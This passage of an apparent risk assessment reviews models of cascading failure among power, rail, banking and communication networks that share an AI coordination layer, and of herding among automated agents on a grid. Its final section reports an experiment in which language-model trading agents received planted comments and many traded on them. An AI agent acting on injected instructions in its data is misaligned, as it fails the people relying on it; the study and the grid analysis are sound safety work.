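The results also depend heavily on how evenly the links are spread. In a random network with an average of five links per node, about 4 percent of nodes have one link or none. With four networks, around 15 percent of sites have one link or none in at least one of them, and this share grows with each added network. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for *random regular* networks, in which every node has the same number of links to randomly chosen nodes. With five links per node, five coupled networks have a threshold of 0.60 instead of 0.76. Their formula gives 0.58 for four networks, so the first shock would have to destroy 42 percent of one network instead of 30 percent.

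A single regular network is slightly weaker than a random one, with a threshold of 0.25 against 0.20. Even links help only when networks depend on each other. Buldyrev and colleagues found the same reversal in networks with a few very well-connected nodes and many poorly connected ones, which resist random failures well on their own but do worse than more even networks when coupled. A major rail junction may depend on a substation at the end of a single line, and if that substation fails, the junction's many connections don't help. An assessor would learn more from a list of sites with only one link than from the average number of links.

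The sudden collapse is less sensitive to the model's details. Counting every node outside the giant component as failed suits communications better than electricity. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang and Yağan, 2018) uses that rule only for the communication network. In the physical network, surviving nodes share a failed node's load equally. The whole system still breaks down abruptly once the initial attack passes a critical size. However, the model keeps the one-to-one partners, which is the assumption an AI layer is most likely to break.

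### A few data centers serving thousands of sites

A shared layer would probably run in a few data centers, each of which could serve every substation, depot and bank in the region. One way to model this is to put all the sites that use a data center into one *dependency cluster*, as in *Percolation in networks composed of connectivity and dependency links* (2011), where the failure of any node takes down the rest of its cluster. But the failure of one depot would not normally stop a data center, so a realistic model needs one-way links. It also has to allow for sites that can switch to another data center.

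Shao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations*, studied two networks in which a node can have several supporters in the other network and works as long as one of them does. Each network follows a version of the earlier law. If the two networks are A and B, then for network A:

P_A = R_A[1 − exp(−cP_B)][1 − exp(−kP_A)]

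Here *R_A* is the share of A's nodes that survive the first shock, and *c* is the average number of supporters that a node in A has in B. The equation for B is the same with the letters swapped. With five links per node and a shock to only one of the networks, the threshold is 0.49 for one-to-one partners. It falls to about 0.31 with an average of five supporters and to about 0.24 with an average of ten, close to the 0.20 of an isolated network. Several supporters per node can therefore remove most of the fragility in the original model, provided the supporters fail independently.

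That protection works only if a site needs any one of its supporters; if it needs all of them, each added supporter makes it weaker. *Percolation of networks with directed dependency links* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2016) models the second case, using one-way dependencies inside a single network. When the collapse is gradual, the threshold is 1/(*Qk*), where *Q* is the share of nodes that depend on no other node and *k* is the average number of links per node. With eight links per node and *Q* at 40 percent, the threshold is 0.31, compared with 0.125 if no node depended on another. It is the same whether the other 60 percent each depend on one node or two.

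An AI layer could easily have both kinds of dependence. A depot may be able to get its schedule from any of three data centers, while each data center needs current readings from the grid, the railway and the banks to produce a usable schedule. A map that shows only the number of links would not distinguish these two cases, so the assessor also has to record which links can replace each other.

Huang's thesis models something closer to a control center. Some nodes in the communication network are operation centers, each center controls a fixed number of power stations, and a station works as long as at least one of its centers does. In simulations with three centers per station and five stations per center, the system always collapsed when fewer than 53 percent of the communication nodes survived the first shock. Above 60 percent, part of the system always kept working, and between those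 levels the outcome varied from run to run. Huang also calculated thresholds that fall from 0.97 with two centers per station to 0.67 with eight. Huang had to set two unknown constants to 1 to calculate them, so the downward trend is more trustworthy than the values.

In another set of simulations, with 2,000 power stations, the system needed fewer centers when each center controlled more stations, and the results began to fluctuate. Huang attributes this to whether the random first shock happened to hit the centers. This is the most useful finding for an AI layer, which might have only three centers in a region. The simulated system would still have 400 if each station had four centers and each center controlled 20 stations. With only three centers, an average over many runs describes almost no individual run, because in most runs the sites either all keep the layer or all lose it.

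A model with one layer node per site leaves out the risk of many sites failing together. In that model, losing 1 percent of the layer nodes at random stops roughly 1 percent of the region's sites, plus a few more through the cascade. If the sites all depend on a single data center with a 1 percent chance of failing, the average loss is nearly the same, but a failure stops every site without local fallback at once.

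### When the hub's own reliability decides the outcome

Suppose a storm gives each data center an independent 30 percent chance of failing, and any one center can run the whole layer. The chance that every site loses the layer is 30 percent with one center, 2.7 percent with three, and about 0.2 percent with five. If the layer had one node per site, losing 30 percent of the nodes would put all four networks at the threshold of collapse. Concentrating the layer in a few centers is therefore safer in most storms and worse in the few that disable every center, as long as the centers fail independently. Three centers that share a transmission line or run the same faulty update are no safer than one.

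To compare failure of the whole layer with an ordinary cascade, let *S* be the share of sites that would still work after a shock if the layer stayed up, and let *q* be the chance that the same shock disables every center. If no site can run without the layer, the expected share still working is (1 − *q*)*S*. The cascade alone disables a share 1 − *S* of the sites, and the possible failure of the layer adds an expected loss of *qS*. Layer failure therefore accounts for more of the expected loss when *q* is larger than (1 − *S*)/*S*.

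For the three infrastructures with five links per node, a storm that destroys 5 percent of the power grid leaves about 92 percent of sites working if the hub stays up. The hub then accounts for most of the expected loss if the storm has more than about an 8 percent chance of stopping it. The chance could easily be higher than that for a hub run from a single data center in the storm's path, but probably not for one run from three well-separated data centers. After a storm that destroyed 40 percent of the grid, the hub's reliability would hardly matter, because the three infrastructures would collapse anyway. Small and medium shocks are far more common, so an assessor should usually start with the hub.

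Some models assume that the hub cannot fail. In *Robustness of Interdependent Networks*, Parandehgheibi and Modiano (2013) connect every router directly to a control center, which cannot fail because it has backup generators. They conclude that a star is the most robust layout for a single network. This is correct as long as the center survives, because one router's failure then cannot cut off another. But backup generators do not protect the center from a software fault.

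With the center safe, the weak points are the routers between it and the substations. Parandehgheibi and Modiano applied their model to the Italian power grid and its communication network. (Much of this field began with Italy's 2003 blackout, although researchers dispute how much communication failures contributed to it.) In their model, destroying both networks would take 13 simultaneous failures. But a few routers controlled a third of the substations, all in the northwest, and losing three of those routers would black out that third of the grid. An extra data center would not have helped those substations.

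The direction of the links can matter as much as their number. In a small example with three substations and three routers, a substation may power one router but be controlled by another, and one failure eventually takes out all six nodes. When the same pairs support each other in both directions, the same first failure spreads no further. Two-way dependence is less dangerous than in the one-to-one model because a node that loses one partner may still have another.

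Sturaro, Silvestri and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks*, spell out what a substation needs in order to use a remote control center:

- at least one of its control centers works;
- at least one local relay node (its entry point to the communication network) works;
- a working path joins that relay node to one of those centers;
- a path in the power grid joins the substation to a working generator.

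A communication node, in turn, fails only when every substation that feeds it has failed. Sturaro and colleagues compared this model with Buldyrev's one-to-one model and a later one by Huang's group, using artificial networks and maps of Minnesota's power and communication networks. They concluded that both older models severely underestimate cascades, which is surprising because critics usually say the one-to-one model exaggerates them. Buldyrev's model fails every node outside the giant component, and the later one fails every node in a cluster below a set size. These rules can fail nodes that would still work, but they can also miss failures because neither model checks whether a substation can reach a working generator or has a usable route to a control center.

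*Robustness of Interdependent Random Geometric Networks* (2017) adds geography by placing the nodes on a map and allowing each to have several nearby supporters. If both networks have enough nodes per square kilometer, they keep a large connected component even after an attack destroys everything in one area. A coordination layer might have enough relay nodes to meet this condition, but it will have too few data centers, so analysts have to check the data centers' locations case by case.

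These hub models depend mainly on the assumption that a power node fails when it loses its control center. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (2014) supports this assumption with the 2003 blackout in North America, in which a lack of fast control and communication contributed to the tripping of many lines and generators. That is a fair argument for a grid already under stress, but the assumption can be wrong under normal conditions. In Rome, ACEA lost control of substations for 83 minutes and no customer lost power. If every site in the region could run safely on its own controls, the hub's failure would reduce efficiency somewhat, and the formula with *q* would no longer apply.

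Between those extremes, the length of outages matters more than their frequency. A layer that is available 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If that time is split into a hundred outages of about five minutes each, none of the five sites on the example map would stop, because even the telephone exchange can manage for four hours. But if it comes as a single outage during a blackout, the exchange's batteries run out halfway through, before its diesel arrives. To judge the hub, the assessor therefore needs the distribution of outage lengths as well as the supplier's availability figure, and can then compare those lengths with the times in the map's third column.

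## Comparing a layer that goes silent with one that issues wrong commands

In a *passive failure*, the layer goes silent, so the sites lose its monitoring and commands. In an *active failure*, it keeps running but issues wrong commands, and sites that follow them may end up worse off than if they had received nothing. An assessor has to weigh the two together because some safeguards reduce one risk but increase the other. For example, letting sites ignore the layer protects them from bad commands but also means they miss some good ones.

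### Failures that nobody notices

In *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures*, Jean-Claude Laprie, Karama Kanoun and Mohamed Kaâniche classify failures in the information system that controls a power grid by whether operators know about them. After a *signalled* failure, operators know that part of the information system is out. An undetected failure leaves a *latent error*, which can be passive or active. A *passive latent error* stops operators from seeing what is happening on the grid, so a broken line may go unnoticed. An *active latent error* changes the grid's configuration without anyone noticing, for instance by disconnecting a working power station.

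A silent AI layer could fall under either of the first two headings. The failure is signalled if the layer's data center loses power and every control room gets an alarm, but it is a latent error if the screens keep showing readings from an hour ago.

Laprie and colleagues then trace how the grid and its information system move from one state to another:

| Information system | Grid, while its own equipment works | Grid, if its own equipment then fails |
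|---|---|---|
| Signalled outage | Runs in a weakened state, perhaps under manual control | Partial power outage that takes longer to repair |
| Passive latent error | Runs normally | Blackout, because nobody contains the fault |
| Active latent error | Runs in a weakened state; more wrong changes can cause a blackout | Blackout |

Only an active error can black out a grid whose equipment is all working. The order of events makes little difference to the results in the last column. If the equipment fails first and the latent error follows, a partial outage still becomes a blackout.

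Latent errors can also accumulate. An unnoticed error goes unrepaired, so a second error can occur, and then a signalled failure, while the first is still present. In the model, the repair that follows an alarm returns the whole information system to normal. That seems optimistic, since staff may fix the fault that raised the alarm and miss an older one. Active errors accumulate more directly, because each unnecessary change leaves the grid a little weaker before the next.

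Their example of a passive error is the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada. Monitoring software had failed, so operators did not contain a problem with a few power lines before it spread.

In a variant of the model for deliberate attacks, the information system reports a power outage that has not happened. Operators reconfigure the grid in response, and their changes weaken it. An advisory AI tool that misreads its data could cause an active failure in the same way, without any attacker.

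The model doesn't include probabilities, so it can't rank these routes by risk. It also assumes that a total outage of the information system is unlikely, because such systems are large and perform many different functions. A layer that runs one AI model in three data centers would have much less of that protection.

### Losing the layer on a calm day and in an emergency

Grid control rooms lose their computer systems fairly often, with little visible harm. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, counted 88 such events in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020, with a median length of about an hour (*Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)*, 2021). None led to the loss of a generator, a transmission line or any customer's supply. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 42 events in 2024, again with no such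 losses, although 27 involved a complete loss of monitoring or control. One event occurred after staff replaced a failed satellite clock and configured the time signal incorrectly.

The drop in numbers from 2018 to 2020 may be partly due to a 2019 rule change that led companies to report fewer partial failures. The absence of customer losses is more convincing, since a blackout is hard to overlook.

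Grids can ride out these outages because much of their control is local. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and every generator can measure that for itself. In the model that Parandehgheibi, Turitsyn and Modiano (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Communication Loss on the Power Grid*, use for a 60-hertz grid, each generator adjusts its output by

ΔP = −(P₀/3)(f − 60)

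where P₀ is its output before the disturbance and *f* is the frequency in hertz. If the frequency drops to 59.7, the generator raises its output by 10 percent without any instruction. Local relays (automatic switches) also disconnect badly overloaded lines and, if the frequency falls far enough, some customers.

Parandehgheibi and colleagues then simulated an emergency on the Italian grid, with 310 junctions, 113 generators and 97 points of demand. They disabled some generators and cut the control center's link to part of the grid. Where the center still had contact, it could turn generators down, cut demand selectively and open lines. Elsewhere, only local controls worked. If those could not stabilize an area, the center separated it from the rest of the grid.

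In one scenario, ten power nodes failed. The center had to cut 6 percent of demand with full communication and 23 percent with partial communication. On average over 100 scenarios, load served also fell as more nodes lost contact, and losing contact did more harm when more generators had failed at the start.

A given number of affected nodes also did more harm as one large block than as scattered small groups, because a large block could contain many generators and customers. When local controls could stabilize every area that had lost contact, the grid served almost as much load as with full communication. The serious losses came from runs in which at least one area could not stabilize itself. An assessor of a shared layer should therefore find out which neighboring sites would lose contact together and whether they could balance supply and demand among themselves.

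Two features of the simulation bias its estimate of harm in opposite directions. The center can always detect which generators have failed, so the results leave out passive latent errors and probably understate the harm from a failure that nobody notices. But the baseline is a mathematically optimal controller that receives every reading instantly. No real control room or AI layer performs that well, so sites would lose less when a real one goes silent.

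The results are strong evidence against the rule, common in the hub models, that a power node fails whenever it loses its controller. Boyaci, Narimani and colleagues (2022) still use this rule in *Spatio-Temporal Failure Propagation in Cyber-Physical Power Systems*, even though they calculate power flows with the full alternating-current equations on test grids of up to 300 junctions. They find that including the communication network can speed up the spread of failures. Their rule makes this result almost unavoidable, because it allows the communication network to remove power nodes but never to help them.

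A site's response to silence is a design choice. Parandehgheibi and colleagues compared holding the site's last settings with shutting off its generation and demand while still letting power pass through. Holding the last settings was better in most runs, by an average of 7 percent of load. Shutting off was better in the others, by an average of 8 percent, and those runs became more common as the damage grew. The dependency map should therefore record what each site will do when it loses the layer.

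### When the commands are wrong

The rule that removes a node when its controller fails is even less useful for active failures. A depot that draws three times its normal power on the layer's instructions would still count as a working node, although it might be overloading the lines around it.

Some older cascade models include devices that act wrongly. In the models that Laprie and colleagues review, relays have hidden defects and may disconnect a healthy line or generator. Repeated simulations give a distribution of blackout sizes. Such errors are common in practice. NERC counted 1,085 protection errors in 2024 against 19,370 protection operations, or about one for every 18. At least one such error occurred in 34 of that year's 60 reported transmission events.

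Comparing those 34 events with the 42 harmless control-room failures does not show that wrong action is worse than silence, because the protection errors did not necessarily cause the events, and some of those errors were failures to act. WECC, which monitors grid reliability in western North America, treats a relay that fails to disconnect a fault, or does so too slowly, as more serious than one that disconnects something unnecessarily, because the fault stays on the grid for longer and more distant relays have to clear it. Silence can be the worse failure for any device whose job is to act in an emergency, and a coordination layer would have that job as well as its routine scheduling.

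Unlike a faulty relay, which affects one piece of equipment, a faulty layer could send the same wrong command to every site. The closest simulations concern sudden, coordinated changes in electricity demand. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulates changes caused by a hostile takeover of household appliances. The grid responds to the change in demand whatever its cause, so the physical results should also apply if an AI layer told every depot and pumping station to draw power at once. The simulations don't indicate how likely an AI layer is to issue such a command.

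Soltan and colleagues predicted severe effects, including a near-total blackout of Poland from a 1 percent rise in demand. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the exercise with standard grid protections, on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 junctions. They found much smaller effects:

| Study | Grid | Sudden change in demand | Outcome |
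|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Small model of the western US grid | 30% rise | Every generator disconnects |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer peak of 2008 | 1% rise | 263 lines fail and 86% of load goes unserved |
| Huang and colleagues | North American regional grid | 1% rise | No protection has to act |
| Huang and colleagues | Same | 10% rise | Relays cut 5% of load; no cascade |
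| Huang and colleagues | Same | 30% rise | Relays cut 25% of load; parts of the grid drift to different frequencies; no blackout |
| Huang and colleagues | Same | 30% fall | Relays disconnect 25% of generation; the grid stabilizes |

One cause of the disagreement is that the small western model left out the relays that disconnect some customers when the frequency drops. Disconnecting them gives the remaining generators a chance to keep up. Huang and colleagues show that, with a 15 percent rise, the same model has a blackout without these relays but not with them.

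The Polish simulation also removed a line as soon as its flow exceeded its rating. Real relays wait, and they wait longer for smaller overloads. Huang and colleagues use a standard formula for the delay in seconds:

T = 0.14 × 0.05 / [(I/Iₜ)^0.02 − 1]

Here *I* is the current in the line and *Iₜ* is the level at which the relay starts timing, set in this model at twice the line's limit. A line carrying three times its limit disconnects after about 0.9 seconds, and one at 2.1 times its limit after about 7 seconds. During that delay, other relays may already have cut enough demand to relieve the line.

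Huang and colleagues also doubt that the Polish model met the *N-1* standard, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component. The Texas grid, for example, keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case it loses several nuclear units together. One percent of its peak demand is about 700 megawatts, roughly a quarter of that reserve. A grid that can replace its largest power stations at short notice should not collapse over an amount that small.

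For a well-run grid, the later study is more believable, especially on the 1 percent case. Its reassuring results for larger changes depend on more generous assumptions. In this model, a line at 1.9 times its limit stays in service indefinitely, though a real one would sag and might touch a tree, which is how the 2003 blackout began. The simulations assume that every relay works as intended, but NERC's error counts show that some don't. They also spread the change in demand evenly across the grid, while a faulty layer might concentrate it in one region, and they cover only a short period after the change.

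Later work fits somewhere between the two. *Analysis of Cascading Failures Due to Dynamic Load-Altering Attacks* (2023) reports that coordinated demand changes rarely cause cascades in simulation, but that the grid is highly vulnerable at peak demand. This is a reason to test a layer's commands against the year's hour of highest demand as well as an average one. Grids may also be becoming more vulnerable. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) points out that they are slowly losing the heavy spinning machinery that slows changes in frequency, so a sudden change in demand has a larger effect.

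Operators have seen changes of this kind on real grids. PJM (2026), the regional grid operator, reported that nearly 4,000 megawatts of data center demand in northern Virginia disconnected unexpectedly on July 22, 2026, and switched to backup generators. Frequency and voltage jumped, and operators had to respond quickly, but the grid kept running. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reported that it was the largest such event in PJM's history.

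No shared AI layer gave an order in Virginia. In a similar loss of 1,500 megawatts in 2024, the data centers' own protection systems dropped the load, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. Each site's response may have been reasonable for that site, but together they caused a problem for the grid. A shared layer could cause a similar problem by sending every depot a command that would be safe for any one of them. Planning studies did not predict the losses of computing load that NERC has analyzed since 2022 (NERC, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the federal energy regulator in November 2026.

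These studies and events all concern electricity. A wrong freight plan or payment schedule would cause damage in a different way, and the demand simulations do not estimate that damage.

### How often each failure would do harm

Suppose, as an invented example, that the layer is silent for 10 hours a year and the region has 12 disturbances a year, such as storms or the loss of a large power station. If silence does harm only when a disturbance strikes during it, and the two are independent, the expected number of disturbances during silence is 12 × 10/8,760, or about 0.014 a year, which is one every 73 years. Now suppose the layer also sends a wrong command to all sites once in ten years. Wrong commands are then about seven times as frequent as harmful silences, and they can do harm without a disturbance.

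The once-in-ten-years figure is a guess, and a new AI layer would have no record from which to estimate it. The figure for silence looks firmer, but it is sensitive to assumptions that are easy to miss:

| Event | Times per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance strikes while the layer is silent, as above | 0.014 | 73 years |
| Same, but the silence comes as ten one-hour outages and each disturbance lasts six hours | 0.096 | 10 years |
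| As in the first row, but each disturbance also has a 1% chance of silencing the layer | 0.134 | 7 years |
| Monitoring fails unnoticed once in ten years, for 30 days, and a disturbance follows | 0.099 | 10 years |
| Wrong command to all sites | 0.100 | 10 years |

The second row allows for outages that begin during a disturbance. With *n* outages of length *L* hours and *m* disturbances of length *D* hours, the expected number of overlaps is nm(L + D)/8,760. Many short outages overlap with more disturbances than one long outage, but each overlap is shorter and may not affect a site with good batteries.

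The third row is the most worrying. If each disturbance has more than about a 0.7 percent chance of knocking out the layer, harmful silence becomes at least as frequent as the wrong command. A storm that cuts power lines could easily knock out a layer that depends on them.

The two failures differ in damage per event as well as in frequency. In the Italian scenario, losing part of the communication network led to the loss of an extra 17 percent of load. In the simulation of a 10 percent rise in demand, relays cut 5 percent. On these figures, the expected loss from wrong commands is only about twice that from independent silence, rather than the seven times that frequency alone would give. This ratio is very rough because the two figures come from different grids and the 17 percent comes from a single scenario. It does show that the more frequent failure need not be the main source of loss.

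### Detection time, limits and refusal

Detecting a silent layer sooner shortens the time during which a disturbance can catch the region unprepared. In the example of the hidden monitoring failure, detection within a day instead of 30 days would reduce harmful coincidences from once in ten years to about once in 300 years. As a simple test, the layer could send each site a time-stamped signal every minute, and the site would raise an alarm if the signals stopped or the time was wrong. This would catch a dead connection or a frozen screen, but not a layer that sends fresh but incorrect readings.

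For wrong commands, the value of quick detection depends on how fast the damage follows. If the layer sends station P5's fuel to another station, P5 still has three days of stock, and a dispatcher who checks the bookings every morning will probably catch the mistake. After the 10 percent rise in demand, the relays started cutting off customers within about two and a half seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. Small errors that accumulate fall between these cases. A layer that issues a new plan every 15 minutes sends 24 bad ones in six hours. To catch them, operators need some readings that don't come through the layer, because if its information about the grid is wrong, it will show them the same errors.

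Limits on commands work even when nobody detects the error. For electricity, the grid's reserve is a rough guide to how large the limit can be. In a grid like that of Texas, a layer that could raise total demand by at most 500 megawatts in ten minutes would use less than a fifth of the 2,700-megawatt reserve, even with its worst possible command. The limit has to cover all the sites together. If the layer controls 1,000 depots and pumping stations and each may add 2 megawatts, together they could add 2,000 megawatts and leave too little reserve for the loss of a large power station. Each site's own controller should enforce its share of the limit, since a fault in the layer could disable a limit that the layer applies to itself. Sudden falls in demand need a limit too, as the events in Virginia show.

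A tight limit can also block the layer's most valuable command. In the Italian scenario, a controller with full communication cut 6 percent of demand to save the rest. On a grid with a peak of 70,000 megawatts, that would be 4,200 megawatts, far more than a limit based on reserves would allow. To avoid this problem, sites could accept large cuts only when their own meters show that the frequency is dangerously low. The layer could then order large cuts in an emergency, while a mistaken order at other times would have little effect. This wouldn't cover every emergency, because a line can be overloaded while the frequency is normal.

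A check of this kind lets sites refuse a command. The refusal has to be automatic for fast commands, but a person may have time to question a fuel booking or a large payment. If sites with 80 percent of the affected load reject a command that would raise demand by 10 percent, demand rises by only 2 percent. But the checks must not run on the layer's own model and data, or they could let the same mistake through at every site.

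Refusing commands can also do harm, because each good command a site rejects is a small passive failure. An assessor can estimate this harm by running the proposed checks on past emergencies and counting the correct commands they would have blocked. In the invented example, checks that stopped nine out of ten wrong commands would reduce harmful ones to one a century, making them rarer than independent silence. Storms that knock out the layer and the grid together would then be the larger problem, and refusing commands doesn't help with those.

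## Testing how many automated agents react to one shared signal

A coordination layer can overload the grid even if every command it sends is correct. If it publishes an electricity price or a demand forecast and leaves each site to respond, every site may respond sensibly, yet their combined demand may exceed what the lines can carry. This is an example of *herding*, in which many agents make the same move because they follow the same signal or each other. Testing one agent alone won't reveal herding, so the assessor has to test many together.

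### Why independent choices average out

Suppose the power draw of each of 1,000 devices varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. If the devices vary independently, some are high while others are low, and most of the variation cancels. If they tend to rise and fall together, part of it remains. For *N* devices with standard deviation *s* and an average correlation *r* between pairs, the variance of their mean is

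Var(mean) = s²[(1 − r)/N + r]

The total's variance is the sum of *N* variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances, which average rs². Dividing this sum by N² gives the formula. Adding devices shrinks the first term but does not change the second.

Multiplying the standard deviation of the mean by *N* gives the standard deviation of the total:

| Average correlation | Total of 1,000 devices, 1 MW each | Total of 100,000 devices, 0.01 MW each |
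|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 MW | 3 MW |
| 0.001 | 45 MW | 32 MW |
| 0.01 | 105 MW | 100 MW |
| 0.1 | 318 MW | 316 MW |
| 0.5 | 707 MW | 707 MW |

With a correlation of 0.1, the total varies ten times as much as it would with independent devices. Splitting the load among 100,000 small devices steadies it greatly if the devices are independent, but makes almost no difference at a correlation of 0.1.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between devices more than triples the variation in the total for all 1,000, yet a correlation that small would go unnoticed in a comparison of two devices. The assessor should therefore measure the total as well as the correlation between pairs. An ordinary week of data can also be misleading, because devices that behave independently on most days may all react at once when a price changes sharply.

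### Devices that wait for the same price

Many utilities would like washing machines, heaters and batteries to run when electricity is cheap, which is often when wind and sunshine are plentiful. *Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (Krause, Börries and Bornholdt, 2013) simulates a million such flexible consumers. Each has a price limit and buys one unit whenever the market price is at or below it. After a purchase, the limit drops to a random lower value because the need is satisfied. While a consumer waits, its limit has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of rising to a random higher value.

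On average, 979 of the million consumers bought at each step. In the peaks, demand was more than 100 times as high, so about a tenth of all consumers were buying at once. The consumers never communicate, but they synchronize because a long spell of high prices leaves more and more of them waiting with high acceptable prices, and they all buy at the first low price.

Waiting is a good strategy for each consumer. Consumers paid 0.65 on average, against an average market price of 1. Prices were below 0.5 only 0.14 percent of the time, but consumers made 16 percent of all purchases at those prices.

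The hundredfold peaks apply only to flexible demand, because the model leaves out everything people use at fixed times. If flexible purchases made up 1 percent of a region's average demand, a hundredfold peak would roughly double the region's total. That would still be far more than most grids could supply at short notice.

*Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in a more realistic setting. Each simulated household has a battery and a controller that charges it when the hourly price is low enough. The emptier the battery, the higher the price the controller accepts. A household uses 0.5 kilowatts on average, and in one set of runs its battery charges at 2 kilowatts, so demand peaks at about 2.5 kilowatts per household when all the batteries charge at once. For 100,000 households, that is 250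 megawatts instead of the usual 50.

Without batteries, the total load was nearly constant and never reached twice its average, but with them it was often close to zero or the maximum. After a long expensive period, the batteries were empty and every controller started charging at the first drop in price, possibly while generation was still scarce. The highest peaks therefore didn't necessarily come when electricity was cheapest. Han and colleagues gave all the households identical batteries and control settings, which probably makes their charging more synchronized than it would be in a real town.

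In both simulations, the price does not respond to demand, as it would in a real market. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) shows that feedback from demand to price can make the swings worse, although it should also help by raising the price when demand surges and so discouraging further buying. In the paper's model, the grid operator sets the price for each interval from a forecast of demand, and the simplest forecast is that demand will stay the same. When a high price reduces demand, the operator forecasts low demand and sets a low price, which makes demand jump.

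Whether the swings die out depends on how strongly demand responds to price compared with how strongly supply does. If the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity is 0.5, a price that starts 10 percent too high is about 5 percent too low in the next interval and then 2.5 percent too high. If the ratio is 1.2, the error grows from 10 percent to 12, 14 and 17. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if the ratio stays below 1 at every price. Batteries and automatic controllers raise the ratio by making demand more responsive.

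One possible solution is to have devices submit bids before the market sets the price. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2017) simulates 1,000 devices, such as air conditioners, that bid this way. Every five minutes, each device sends a bid based on its room's temperature, and a coordinator sets a price that keeps total demand within the local line's limit.

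The price started at $42 per megawatt-hour, too high for most of the devices to run, and the rooms drifted to similar temperatures. When the price fell to $20, demand rose to the limit and stayed there. When it fell to $9, demand began to swing widely, because groups of devices cooled their rooms and switched off together while other groups switched on as their rooms warmed. Giving the devices different target temperatures didn't stop the oscillations, since the rooms' distances from their targets still became synchronized. The bids covered only the next five minutes, so the coordinator couldn't detect from them that hours of high prices were aligning the rooms.

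### Rules that many sites followed at once

On July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The line's automatic switches tried three times at each end to reconnect it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection worked correctly every time. But about 1,500 megawatts of data center load moved to backup power, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* reports that 60 sites were involved.

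Most of the load, about 1,260 megawatts, disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Data center owners told NERC that many sites count voltage dips. Typically, if three occur within a minute, the site switches to its own generators and stays on them until someone reconnects it by hand. NERC (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". The rule makes sense for a single site, because repeated dips can signal worse trouble and the site's batteries last only long enough to start a generator.

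If each of the 60 sites had an independent 1 percent chance of disconnecting in a given minute, ten or more would disconnect together about once in two billion minutes. At an average of 25 megawatts per site, the loss at the third dip equaled the load of about 50 sites. Estimates based on how often individual sites disconnect would therefore not have predicted the event.

The larger loss on July 22, 2026, happened in two stages. In the timeline in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), 2,970 megawatts of load left the grid during a line's attempts to reconnect, and another 1,099 megawatts left about a minute later. PJM explains that the first departure raised the grid's voltage, which caused more data centers to disconnect.

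Operators brought the grid back within its limits in nine minutes, and the customers reconnected within half an hour. Other loads besides data centers react this way, and NERC (2026) has reviewed similar reductions at cryptocurrency mines. The reliability standards due by the end of 2026 will not include requirements for the voltage or frequency disturbances such sites must tolerate. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

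Germany once had a similar rule that required solar installations to shut down when the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz, slightly above the normal 50, because oversupply raises the frequency. While there were few installations, this helped balance supply and demand. As solar power grew, the same rule could have removed up to 9 gigawatts at once, about as much as ten large power stations produce. Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017), in *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?*, write that such a loss would have led to a cascade and a blackout in Europe.

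An engineer checking one German solar roof or one Virginian data center would have found nothing wrong. But the rules these sites followed were explicit settings, so someone could have listed them and added up the power they controlled. AI agents that run on the same model may share a tendency that nobody wrote down, and the only way to find it is to observe what the agents do.

### What language-model agents have done in experiments

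Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they estimated how strongly it traded on the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They subtracted that part of its behavior and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. The remaining behavior was more alike in pairs of more capable models. Its variance would be 0.021 for a single model and at least 0.010 for an average over any number of such models, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5.

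Ross and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining behavior is not error. The scenarios also varied recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, and more capable models may interpret these in the same sensible way. The result is also less certain than it looks from the statistics, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so are not independent.

Ross and colleagues simulated a market that mixed AI traders with traders who bought and sold at random. All the AI traders in a run used the same model, from Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini family. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As the share of AI traders rose, the price followed the true value more closely. With only AI traders, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1.

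Every agent then received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets made up entirely of AI agents, the average error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders alone. Only 42 percent of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price toward the true value, compared with 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68 percent for Gemini. When the comments were generic and mixed, the figure was 100 percent for all three.

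This was a harsh test because every comment told the agents to trade on the lower value, so it partly measured whether models obey instructions in their data. But a layer that sends the same mistaken forecast to every site would create much the same situation, and the sites would have even more reason to trust it.

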